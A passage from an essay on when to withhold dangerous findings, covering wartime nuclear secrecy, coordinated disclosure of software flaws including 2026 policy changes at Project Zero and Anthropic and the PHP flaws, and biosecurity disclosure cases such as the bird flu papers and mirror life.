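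Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use, since spies had already supplied most of the contents, and that it mainly confirmed reports that Soviet officials did not fully trust. Michael Gordin, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gave it more weight in a talk for the Carnegie Council (2010). He said that Beria let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see the stolen papers, and made them sign for what they read. The papers were also haphazard, often out of date and without scales, so nobody could use them to work out how big a factory had to be. The Smyth Report, which the Soviets translated and distributed widely, set out how many plants were needed and the order of the processes.

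Both can be right, because they concern different readers. Kurchatov learned little from the report, but an engineer who was not allowed to know about the spies could learn a great deal. Many Soviet physicists were shocked in the late 1980s to discover how much had been stolen. The project could give the report to its whole workforce.

The Smyth Report would also have mattered far more if Soviet espionage had failed. Ord cites an estimate by the historian Richard Rhodes that spying saved the Soviet Union two years, mainly because Soviet physicists heard about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the report came out.

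One passage became useful partly because of an attempt to withdraw it. Some by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor, which engineers call poisoning. The Army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, revealed in one sentence that unexpected poisoning had very nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. Groves had considered the subject a borderline secret. Princeton University Press left the sentence out of its new edition in September.

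In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. According to Restricted Data, its editors had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they included the missing sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had screened the report in great detail and that the secret was lost. The cut showed anyone comparing the two editions which sentence the Americans regretted printing.

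The translation proves that the Soviets had the sentence, but not how they noticed it. A reader of the blog checked other editions and found that the British one, also from 1945, included the sentence. A translator could have found it there without looking for deletions. Ord states as fact that comparing editions alerted the Soviets to the problem. This is likely, but it is an inference.

### What silence costs

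If researchers stay silent about a danger, people who need to prepare for it may not hear of it in time. The French paper of April 1939 alarmed the British physicist George Thomson as well as the Germans, and he warned his government and began experiments with uranium. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein argues that the impetus for the Manhattan Project came from Britain and not from the committee that followed Einstein's letter. If Joliot had kept quiet and nobody in Britain had heard his result, the Allies, like the Germans, might have started later. Szilárd's plan addressed this risk by sending manuscripts to friendly laboratories, though it would have told the public nothing.

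Mistakes also last longer when few people can check them. British physicists, like the Germans, wrongly rejected graphite for reactors, and the Americans who knew better corrected them only later. For two years the Americans themselves overlooked the approach to a uranium bomb that would work. The British sent them the MAUD report in 1941, but Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, had to cross the Atlantic to find out why nobody had replied. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wrote to President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

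Secrecy gave Groves an advantage in arguments he might otherwise have lost. After the war he predicted that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium deposits. This was classified, so he had to defend his prediction on other grounds, and outsiders could not reply that the known deposits might be only a small share of the world's uranium, which turned out to be true. Other experts expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but none of them could show that their information was better than his. Houghton writes that officials and scientists settled on 1953 as the earliest probable date, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

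The public had no say in this. The American programme spent $1.83 billion and at its peak employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss it. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had received full terms and a chance to surrender. The petition went through James Byrnes, an adviser who opposed it, and never reached the president. Groves fired many of the signers. They could not take their case to the newspapers or Congress because the bomb was secret, and Szilárd had done more than anyone to start that secrecy.

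Even the Smyth Report, which was supposed to let citizens judge for themselves, gave them a lopsided account. Restricted Data (2017) agrees with critics that the report emphasized physics at the expense of chemistry.

The secrecy that caused these problems also lasted longer than planned. The physicists who began it expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war. Wellerstein describes control of it passing from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials and, by 1943, to the Army.

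The risk that someone will notice a gap depends on who is looking. Flerov could read the missing papers as evidence because he knew the field and had published in it. A violent group without scientists would probably not have noticed, so this risk applies mainly when an author is trying to keep a secret from capable states or companies.

### How much delay the silence bought

The main benefit of withholding is delay, and its length varied greatly between countries. Turner withheld a paper on his idea for a plutonium bomb in May 1940. German scientists had worked out the idea themselves by July, and British scientists by early 1941. The Soviet Union did not have it until spies supplied it in 1943. Withholding the paper therefore delayed Germany, the country Szilárd was worried about, by about two months, and the Soviet Union, which was neutral in 1940, by nearly three years.

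Graphite is the strongest example in favor of secrecy. German experiments later in 1940 indicated, wrongly, that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so the Germans turned to heavy water, which was rare and which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed them. A paper by Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1938, would have been harder to overlook. The secrecy probably did preserve the German mistake, but this is less certain than Weart's account suggests.

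The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to study Szilárd. MIRI's summary of the study, *New report*, concludes that his efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events could have gone. For example, if secrecy had a one-in-ten chance of delaying Germany by two years and otherwise had no effect, the expected delay would be about ten weeks. MIRI adds that the delay may not have made much difference, because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. German physicists did not try the best arrangement of uranium in a reactor until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

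MIRI also says that Szilárd's secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot's refusal. This understates what the effort achieved, since the graphite and plutonium papers were both held back a year later. Nobody in 1940 could have known that the German project would stumble, and delaying a few papers was then a precaution with few drawbacks. The military secrecy that grew out of it did more harm.

### When withholding works

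Withholding a finding works best when few people know it, all of them cooperate, and nobody is watching for missing publications. The fission secrets met these conditions to different degrees.

| Secret | Few people knew | Everyone cooperated | Nobody watched for the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, 1939 | Yes, two groups | No, Joliot published | Never tested | In print within weeks |
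| Graphite figure, 1940 | Mostly, but Soviet physicists published their own | Yes, after Pegram stepped in | Probably, in Germany | Germany never corrected its mistake |
| Plutonium idea, 1940 | Yes, but experts could work it out | No, Berkeley published a clue | Unknown in Germany | Germany had the idea in two months |
| The American bomb project | No, thousands of scientists | No, some spied | No, Flerov was looking | Moscow knew by early 1942 |
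| Sentence on poisoning, 1945 | No, about 1,000 copies were out | No, a British edition kept it | No, a Soviet specialist was probably comparing editions | In the Russian translation |

The number of people who know a secret is a poor guide if many others could discover it independently. An author needs to estimate the rediscovery rate, the share of secret findings that someone else makes within a given time. Joliot guessed at this rate and greatly overestimated how many competitors he had. He could have checked by replying to Szilárd's letter in February.

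Researchers are more willing to keep quiet when they lose less by it. Joliot feared losing credit and money, but Szilárd's telegram dealt only with credit. Breit succeeded in 1940 with much the same offer to guarantee the dates of withheld papers, but he also had standing in the National Academy of Sciences, and the German army was overrunning France. Authors who want colleagues to keep quiet in peacetime have no such emergency, so they may need to pay them for the papers they give up, as Szilárd suggested.

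Hiding the gap in publication is harder. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but Flerov still noticed how little was being published on the subject. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to prevent this. A researcher who never starts a public series of papers leaves a less noticeable gap than one who stops partway through. An author who has already published a dangerous sentence may do better to keep it in the next edition than to delete it.

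Anyone who withholds a finding should set a date to check for signs that the decision has gone wrong. If a rival has published the same result, the silence no longer protects anyone and still keeps the public uninformed. If a colleague on the same side repeats an error that the finding would have corrected, as the British did with graphite, whoever withheld it should tell that colleague privately at once.

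## Disclosing software flaws

Szilárd had to guess how soon somebody else would find what he withheld. People who search software for security flaws face the same problem so often that they have begun to measure it. A report of a flaw is also an unusually practical kind of risk writing, because a company can use the description to repair the flaw and an attacker can use it to break in. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack, a patch is a change that removes the flaw, and a zero-day flaw is one the maker has no patch for yet.

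### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

A researcher can keep a flaw secret, as intelligence agencies do with flaws they want to use themselves. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything at once. Users can then switch off the software and the maker has to respond in public, but attackers learn of the flaw on the same day. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

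At first, the software's maker usually decided when a flaw would be made public. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, was unimpressed by the results because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A company has little reason to fix a flaw quickly if it thinks nobody else knows about it.

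The team therefore set a deadline of its own. From 2021 until November 2026 the rules were as follows.

1. On day 0 the team sends the maker a detailed technical description.
2. If the maker releases a patch by day 90, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A patch on day 40 leads to publication on day 70.
3. If the maker will miss day 90 but commits to a patch within 14 more days, the team can wait, and it publishes by day 120 at the latest.
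4. Otherwise it publishes on day 90 without a patch.

Software makers usually meet the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws in the decade to July 2025, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks. Project Zero published the remaining 60, or 3%, unpatched. It also reports that one company became 40% faster at responding over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

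The team picked those two companies itself, and both might have improved anyway. It also acknowledges that some software makers have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported and that attackers could have used just as well.

### Whether published exploits help attackers

Project Zero publishes sample exploit code as well as descriptions, and it denies that this gives attackers much of an advantage. Breaking into a modern phone usually takes several flaws in sequence, and a typical report covers only one of them. An attacker with the skill to supply the rest could usually have built a similar attack from other flaws. Project Zero also says attackers reuse its work about as often whether it publishes before or after a patch. It gives no figures for this and has an obvious interest in the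 answer.

The argument is sound for hard targets, but not for a complete exploit for an easy one, which is the kind of working code that Shevlane and Dafoe expect to help people with little skill. The team concedes that attackers may quickly repurpose a full sequence. The head start therefore goes mainly to unskilled attackers, and only when the code is nearly ready to use. Defenders can use the same code to check whether a patch works and to recognise an attack in progress.

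### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends on how likely others are to find it too. Ablon and Bogart estimated this rediscovery rate for the RAND Corporation in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using a collection of zero-day exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses the results for American policy on government stockpiles, puts the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days at less than 1%. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. The article argues that if intelligence agencies have the same experience, the public gains relatively little from prompt disclosure.

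There is no simple way to work out one of these numbers from the other. If the risk were the same every day, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 3.5% of flaws surfaced within 90 days. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues treat how long a flaw stays undiscovered and undisclosed as a separate question from what percentage of flaws other people discover independently.

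Lawfare also warns that the collection is small and possibly unusual, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret wants to know how often a rival's spies find it, but spies don't announce what they find. The public count therefore misses some of the finders who matter most and includes many researchers who are no threat.

Project Zero's experience suggests a higher rate. It has growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the flaws it reports. It cannot say how often this happens, but it happens regularly enough to affect its policy. Both accounts could be accurate. Project Zero studies phones and browsers, which attackers also study, while the owner of an exploit collection has good reason to prefer flaws that others will probably overlook. The rediscovery rate depends on how many capable people are examining the same code,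 so a rate from one collection may be badly wrong for another, or for the same software a few years later.

### When a deadline reduces exposure

Suppose an attacker has a chance *q* of independently finding a flaw within 90 days, with the chance growing evenly over that period. Exposure can then be defined as the expected number of days an attacker knows about the flaw while users have no patch.

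Suppose the maker takes 180 days to patch a flaw that is reported privately with no deadline. An attacker has a 2*q* chance of finding the flaw in that time and, if they do, finds it with 90 days left on average, so the expected exposure is 180*q* days. Now suppose there is a 90-day deadline, and 96% of makers patch on day 90 while the other 4% patch 30 days after publication. The expected exposure is 45*q* days while the flaw is private, plus 4% of 30 days, or 1.2 days, once it is public.

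A 30-day deadline leaves attackers less time, but more makers will miss it. The table assumes that a quarter of makers miss it, again by 30 days. It also assumes that a maker rushes out a patch in 14 days if the researcher publishes immediately.

| Policy | Exposure in days | If *q* is 1% | If *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report, no deadline | 180*q* | 1.8 | 36 |
| 90-day deadline | 45*q* + 1.2 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
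| 30-day deadline | 5*q* + 7.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Immediate publication | 14 | 14 | 14 |

At a rediscovery rate of 1%, slightly above RAND's estimate, a 90-day deadline makes almost no difference. At 20%, it saves nearly 26 days. The 30-day deadline becomes better than the 90-day one when the rediscovery rate passes about 16%.

These sums make publication look better than it is, because they treat a day on which one spy agency knows a flaw as equal to a day on which every criminal does. If a public day is five times as bad, the 90-day deadline comes to 15 days at the 20% rate, still much less than the 36 days with no deadline. But the 30-day deadline comes to 38.5 days, slightly worse than no deadline. Whether a short deadline protects people depends at least as much on how many makers can meet it as on how often attackers rediscover flaws.

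### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that came close to isolating Bostrom's attention hazard. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero announced the product, its maker, the date of the report and the deadline, but kept all technical details private until the usual date.

Willis (2025) said the trial was for companies that build other people's components into their products. A chip maker may finish a patch long before a phone maker passes it on, and with an early notice the phone maker knows to ask for it. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and expected it to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws without helping attackers, since everybody already assumes that complicated software has flaws.

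A commenter in a Hacker News thread on the trial, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), objected that this reasoning fails for small, stable open-source projects. Anyone can read each change to their code, and fewer than ten changes in 90 days might concern security. Although the announcement contains no details, an attacker who knows that a fix is coming can watch for it among these few changes and race to write an exploit before users install it.

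The results do not settle the dispute. Project Zero's *reporting transparency* lists 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and makers had resolved by early November, in a median of 42 days. Six more were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. But the trial's main aim was to get patches to users sooner, and the list gives the date the first user's device was protected as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws. For the other eleven, that date is the day of the patch itself. Those flaws were in products such as Windows and VirtualBox, whose makers supply users directly, so the list has no such dates for the supply chains that the trial was meant to speed up.

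The trial also had no comparison group, because Google announced every flaw. It could have announced a random half and compared the two halves on how soon users got patches and how often attackers struck. The policy it adopted in November 2026 came without an evaluation of the trial.

### What AI changed in 2026

That new policy was a response to AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Attackers have similar tools, so somebody else is more likely to find the same flaw. They can also build an exploit from a patch so fast that she suggests treating the delay as zero. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gave much the same reasons for shortening the company's own deadline and reported a rising rate of rediscovery.

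Neither gives a figure for rediscovery. Google and Anthropic also sell AI models that can find flaws, so they can see the trend early, but they also benefit when people think such models are powerful. Their new rules are better evidence of what they believe, because a shorter deadline creates more work for their own engineers too.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws, 45 for others |
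| Extra wait after a patch | None | 30 days before full technical details, down from 45 |
| Flaws that take longer to fix | Rare exceptions | A timetable agreed with the maker |

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether severe flaws should have a shorter deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline because it changes how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. The exposure sums partly support her. If a flaw does twice the harm, silence and publication both become twice as harmful, so the better choice stays the same. But a maker with too few engineers to fix every flaw at once has to choose which to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline gives severe flaws priority.

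Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about how much a patch reveals to attackers. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day grace period after a patch because it thinks attackers can already work out the flaw from the patch, and users who believe the details are secret may feel safer than they are. Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing details. If Silvanovich is right, waiting holds back only attackers without good AI tools, a shrinking group. Project Zero's fixed date can also delay disclosure. When a maker patches on day 10, the details now stay private until day 90, whereas the old rules would have released them on day 40.

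Google is shortening its deadline in steps because the software makers it consulted feared that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. Some makers might also decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Anthropic has already left some serious flaws unpublished past its 90-day deadline and given their maintainers 30 more days.

### The PHP flaws

The largest test of coordinated disclosure in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. An outside audit had found one of two serious flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's security team then failed to agree on a repair. Every option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw, so work stalled and restarted for months.

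Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits, and that the alarm in August 2026 set off two months of private preparation. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from the episode.

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix, using AI to look for ways around it.
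2. Companies that distribute or host the software, or protect it, get a head start.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans are firm, maintainers tell a wider circle of operators.
5. After the patch, responders publish guidance and help people to install it.

The secrecy failed shortly before the patches were released. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the release, and says mass activity began shortly after it. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the foundation accused Chainguard, a software company, of breaking the embargo. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) considers the process a model in some ways until it "broke down" at the critical point.

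The early attackers may have learned of the flaws from a leak, in which case fewer people should have known about them, or found the flaws themselves, in which case the patch should have come sooner. These remedies conflict. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits another firm, Wiz, with discovering both flaws independently, which would make rediscovery more plausible. Krazit, citing the PHP Foundation, reports that Wiz verified them later. Even if OpenAI is right, one case is not enough to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered.

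The harm was small, given that the software runs most of the web. Whittaker thinks the response largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the American government. That count is from the first week, when skilled intruders might still have been undetected. Hundreds of sites also went offline on the day of the patches, many as a precaution.

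Two months of secrecy probably allowed useful preparation, but the two years of inaction before it were a mistake. The maintainers had waited because no exploit was known, and AI then produced one. But a strict 30-day deadline would have expired in September with no patch ready, unless it had made everyone work twice as fast.

### Whether the same rules suit AI research

AI researchers borrowed three arguments for openness from computer security: attackers will find out anyway, defenders need to know, and secrecy is a poor defence. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework for checking these claims field by field. It compares what attackers and defenders each gain from a publication.

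It asks whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. It also asks whether they would read and understand the publication, and how much else they would need to use it. A result meant for defence can also help attackers, as when somebody studies a detector to learn how to evade it.

Defenders face the same questions about what they already know and can use, as well as questions about how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it spreads. The table applies the framework to a web browser that updates itself, an old router whose maker has stopped issuing patches, and software that imitates voices.

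| Factor | Browser | Old router | Imitated voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would know anyway | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Often, and they have years to look | Some states would, most criminals would not |
| Attackers can use it | With skill, or with a complete exploit | The same, and the exploit keeps working | Easily, once a tool is public |
| Defenders learn something new | Yes, what to repair | Yes, what to unplug | Little, once they know that voices can be faked |
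| People available to find a solution | The maker's engineers | Perhaps nobody | Telephone companies and researchers |
| A solution exists | Usually within weeks | Only replacement or isolation | Detectors, which attackers can train against |
| The solution spreads | Automatically | One owner at a time | As people change their habits |

The router case is more like the voices case than the browser case. In a similar case from 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no complete fix except to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute to a clash of cultures, since he came from a field where a fix can reach everyone quickly.

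Suppose owners keep a faulty router for three years and never update it. If a researcher publishes the flaw, attackers can use it for all 1,095 days. If the researcher keeps quiet, the expected exposure is about 65 days when the rediscovery rate is 1% per 90 days, and about 700 days when it is 20%. Publication then helps only if it persuades owners to replace or isolate the router within about 65 days in the first case, or 700 in the second. The problem also affects servers, many of which run outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire.

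Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing. The factors they weigh still apply to software that is rarely patched, but their comparison between whole fields does not hold there. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct it for every user in an afternoon, as it could a website, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. An author should therefore consider how a fix would reach the people at risk, and give little weight to whether the work is called security or AI.

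### Choosing whom to tell, and when

For software that updates itself, the researcher should report the flaw privately and set a deadline that most makers can meet. That is now nearer 90 days than 30, but the right deadline is getting shorter as attackers get better tools. For equipment that owners rarely update, the researcher can tell operators how to isolate it, publish the precautions and hold back working exploit code. In either case, releasing a patch quietly no longer does much to hide the flaw.

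Each extra person told about a flaw early can help prepare for its disclosure but can also leak it. If fifty organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Project Zero refuses most requests to share its reports early because of this risk, while OpenAI's plan includes whole industries and governments. Telling more people early makes sense when many companies must change their products on the same day, as with PHP, but otherwise it mostly adds risk.

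An attack before the deadline is the clearest sign that the researcher has waited too long. A second, independent report of the flaw is an earlier sign. In either case, users need precautions at once, even if the patch isn't ready. The deadline is too short if many makers start missing it or neglect worse flaws to meet it. When a patch has been out for months and most machines still lack it, the researcher should write mainly for the machines' owners rather than the maker.

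## Publishing research and warnings on dangerous biology

Biological dangers, like flaws in old routers, are usually hard to fix because any remedy has to reach people one at a time, and there may be no remedy. Google's Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A similar deadline in biology would usually expire long before defenders were ready. The fastest vaccine effort in history, against Covid-19, took about eleven months from the release of the virus's genome to the first approval, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Journals cannot recall a published result, and people stay vulnerable to a germ until somebody develops a drug or vaccine.

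A biology paper, however, is much less ready to use than exploit code. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which publishing one piece matters less when many others are missing. The most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find, and it may be practical skill that no paper contains. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme failed largely for lack of skill and materials. This protection is shrinking as techniques get cheaper, so Lewis and colleagues want authors to judge how hazardous a result will be in future as well as how hazardous it is now.

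### Soviet weapons and Western biology

Governments can hire skilled people, so an idea alone may be enough to make them act. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the most important example. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In the early 1970s leading scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that molecular biology could produce new kinds of weapons and that the country had to catch up. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid a huge expansion of weapons research.

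Ovchinnikov and his colleagues could cite Western journals to show how fast the field was moving. But they also wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology, and the armed forces were the most likely source. The Soviet Union had run a germ weapons programme since the 1920s, and many officials doubted that the United States had really given up its own in 1969. Open science therefore probably influenced the direction and size of the programme more than the decision to have one. The evidence comes largely from participants' accounts from after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is weaker than Zawahiri's letter.

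Ordinary research, rather than warnings, impressed these readers. The Asilomar conference in California, the best-known early discussion of the dangers of genetic engineering, took place in 1975, after the decision. No single author could have prevented the expansion by withholding a paper, because the argument for it rested on the progress of a whole field. To hide that progress, Western governments would have had to classify much of modern biology, including the work that led to new medicines.

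The Soviet investment also achieved less than its size suggests. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy and poor organisation held the programme back, partly by keeping its scientists from learning from one another.

### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. They estimated that an attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and wanted the government to do more than issue voluntary guidelines. *One Study, Two Paths*, an overview of research that people could misuse, ranks their paper among the most contentious examples of such research.

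Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, objected to the paper, calling it a "road map for terrorists" in a letter quoted in Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed the paper for four weeks, then published it on 28 June "as originally accepted", as McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued that terrorists would learn nothing new from it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he also thought alerting the public and state governments would help the federal government get every dairy to adopt safer pasteurisation.

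In HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, a spokesman for the department complained that the department would have to deal with any consequences and the academy would not. This is a fair point about who should decide, but the department also had a reason to undervalue the benefits of publicity, because Wein was criticising the government's precautions.

Other critics thought the paper was wrong rather than dangerous. An analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists called it a mathematical model based on a thin supposition about what terrorists could do. Leitenberg similarly disputed that terrorists could easily obtain the toxin, at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). If he was right, the paper was less useful to terrorists than Simonson feared, but also a worse guide for defenders.

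Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association told the same workshop that government scientists had studied the scenario in the 1950s and concluded that pasteurisation made the threat negligible. The Food and Drug Administration had also raised it with the industry in 2002, he said. But the government had never published its tests on milk, so Wein relied on published tests of foods such as creamed corn and tomato soup, which suggested that the toxin was harder to destroy. Detlefsen spoke for companies that wanted people to keep buying milk, but if his account is accurate, keeping the milk tests secret helped to produce the alarming estimate that the government then tried to suppress.

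The dispute also attracted attention. Detlefsen counted coverage in more than 500 newspapers, some of it about the attempted suppression. There has been no known attack of this kind since, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that publication was safe. The benefit of publication is also hard to identify. Wein acknowledged that dairies had already improved pasteurisation after the attacks of September 2001, so his estimate of deaths is probably too high.

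### The bird flu papers

The academy recommended the milk paper as a case study for a new federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2011 the board had to consider a more serious hazard. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The World Health Organization confirmed 860 human cases of H5N1 from 2003 to 2018, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate may be lower, since doctors are less likely to test mild cases, but a version that spread between people could still have been catastrophic.

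In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mainly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

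The board met again in March and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, so it looked less dangerous than the press had reported. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged a one-sided meeting. Both papers appeared in full within three months, after the Dutch government granted Fouchier an export licence.

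The board also had little choice in practice. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 had offered only open publication or classification, and nobody could sensibly classify work that scientists had already done in the open. Redaction was possible only under export controls. The first recommendation depended on giving the missing details to the health officials who needed them, but there was no system for doing so.

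Lewis and colleagues point out that publishing the details could help somebody make a pandemic virus, while withholding them could stop surveillance laboratories from recognising a natural one. They consider the argument largely unresolved. Nobody has publicly traced a weapon to the papers, but a state that built one would hide it. The clearest consequence was earlier review, because new American policies required officials to vet proposals for such research before funding them.

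### Data for vetted readers

Another group had a better channel for its warning by 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a toxin or dangerous virus. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, led from Microsoft, showed in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025) that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

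The team treated the weakness like a software flaw and used coordinated disclosure, helping the makers of the screening tools improve them before it published in *Science*. The improved tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The paper described the problem and the repair, but the team gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a non-profit that releases them only to applicants it has vetted. The team had raised the hazard itself and *Science* accepted these terms, so no public dispute drew attention to the withheld material.

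This was close to a 2018 suggestion by Lewis and colleagues, who listed checking who gets access as one option between openness and secrecy. It suited this case unusually well because screening software had only a few makers, who could update it quickly. The repair does not affect companies that don't screen orders, and American law in 2025 did not require them to screen.

Restricted access can also leave mistakes uncorrected, as secrecy did with graphite. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed there was no treatment, which meant few other groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think withholding the sequence may have increased the risk. IBBIS can reduce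 this problem by giving access to independent critics as well as companies, and by answering them quickly.

### How the mirror life warning came about

The scientists who warned about mirror life had to decide whether to publicise a danger that few people had considered, though they had no dangerous result to publish. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), nobody had made one by November 2026, and scientists might need ten to thirty years to do so.

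Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the first warning about mirror life to 1992, when chemists at Purdue University briefly remarked that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. *Wired* repeated the warning in 2010, and biologists largely ignored both. In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended.

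The foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million that year to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese, German and European funders also supported work on mirror biology. Scientists were already pursuing the technology while its danger was neglected, because they were attracted by the challenge and by possible medicines.

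Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began studying the risk from mirror cells with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which started funding the work in 2019. In February 2022 he described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted leading ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells threatened human existence. One member of the group, Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, changed her mind.

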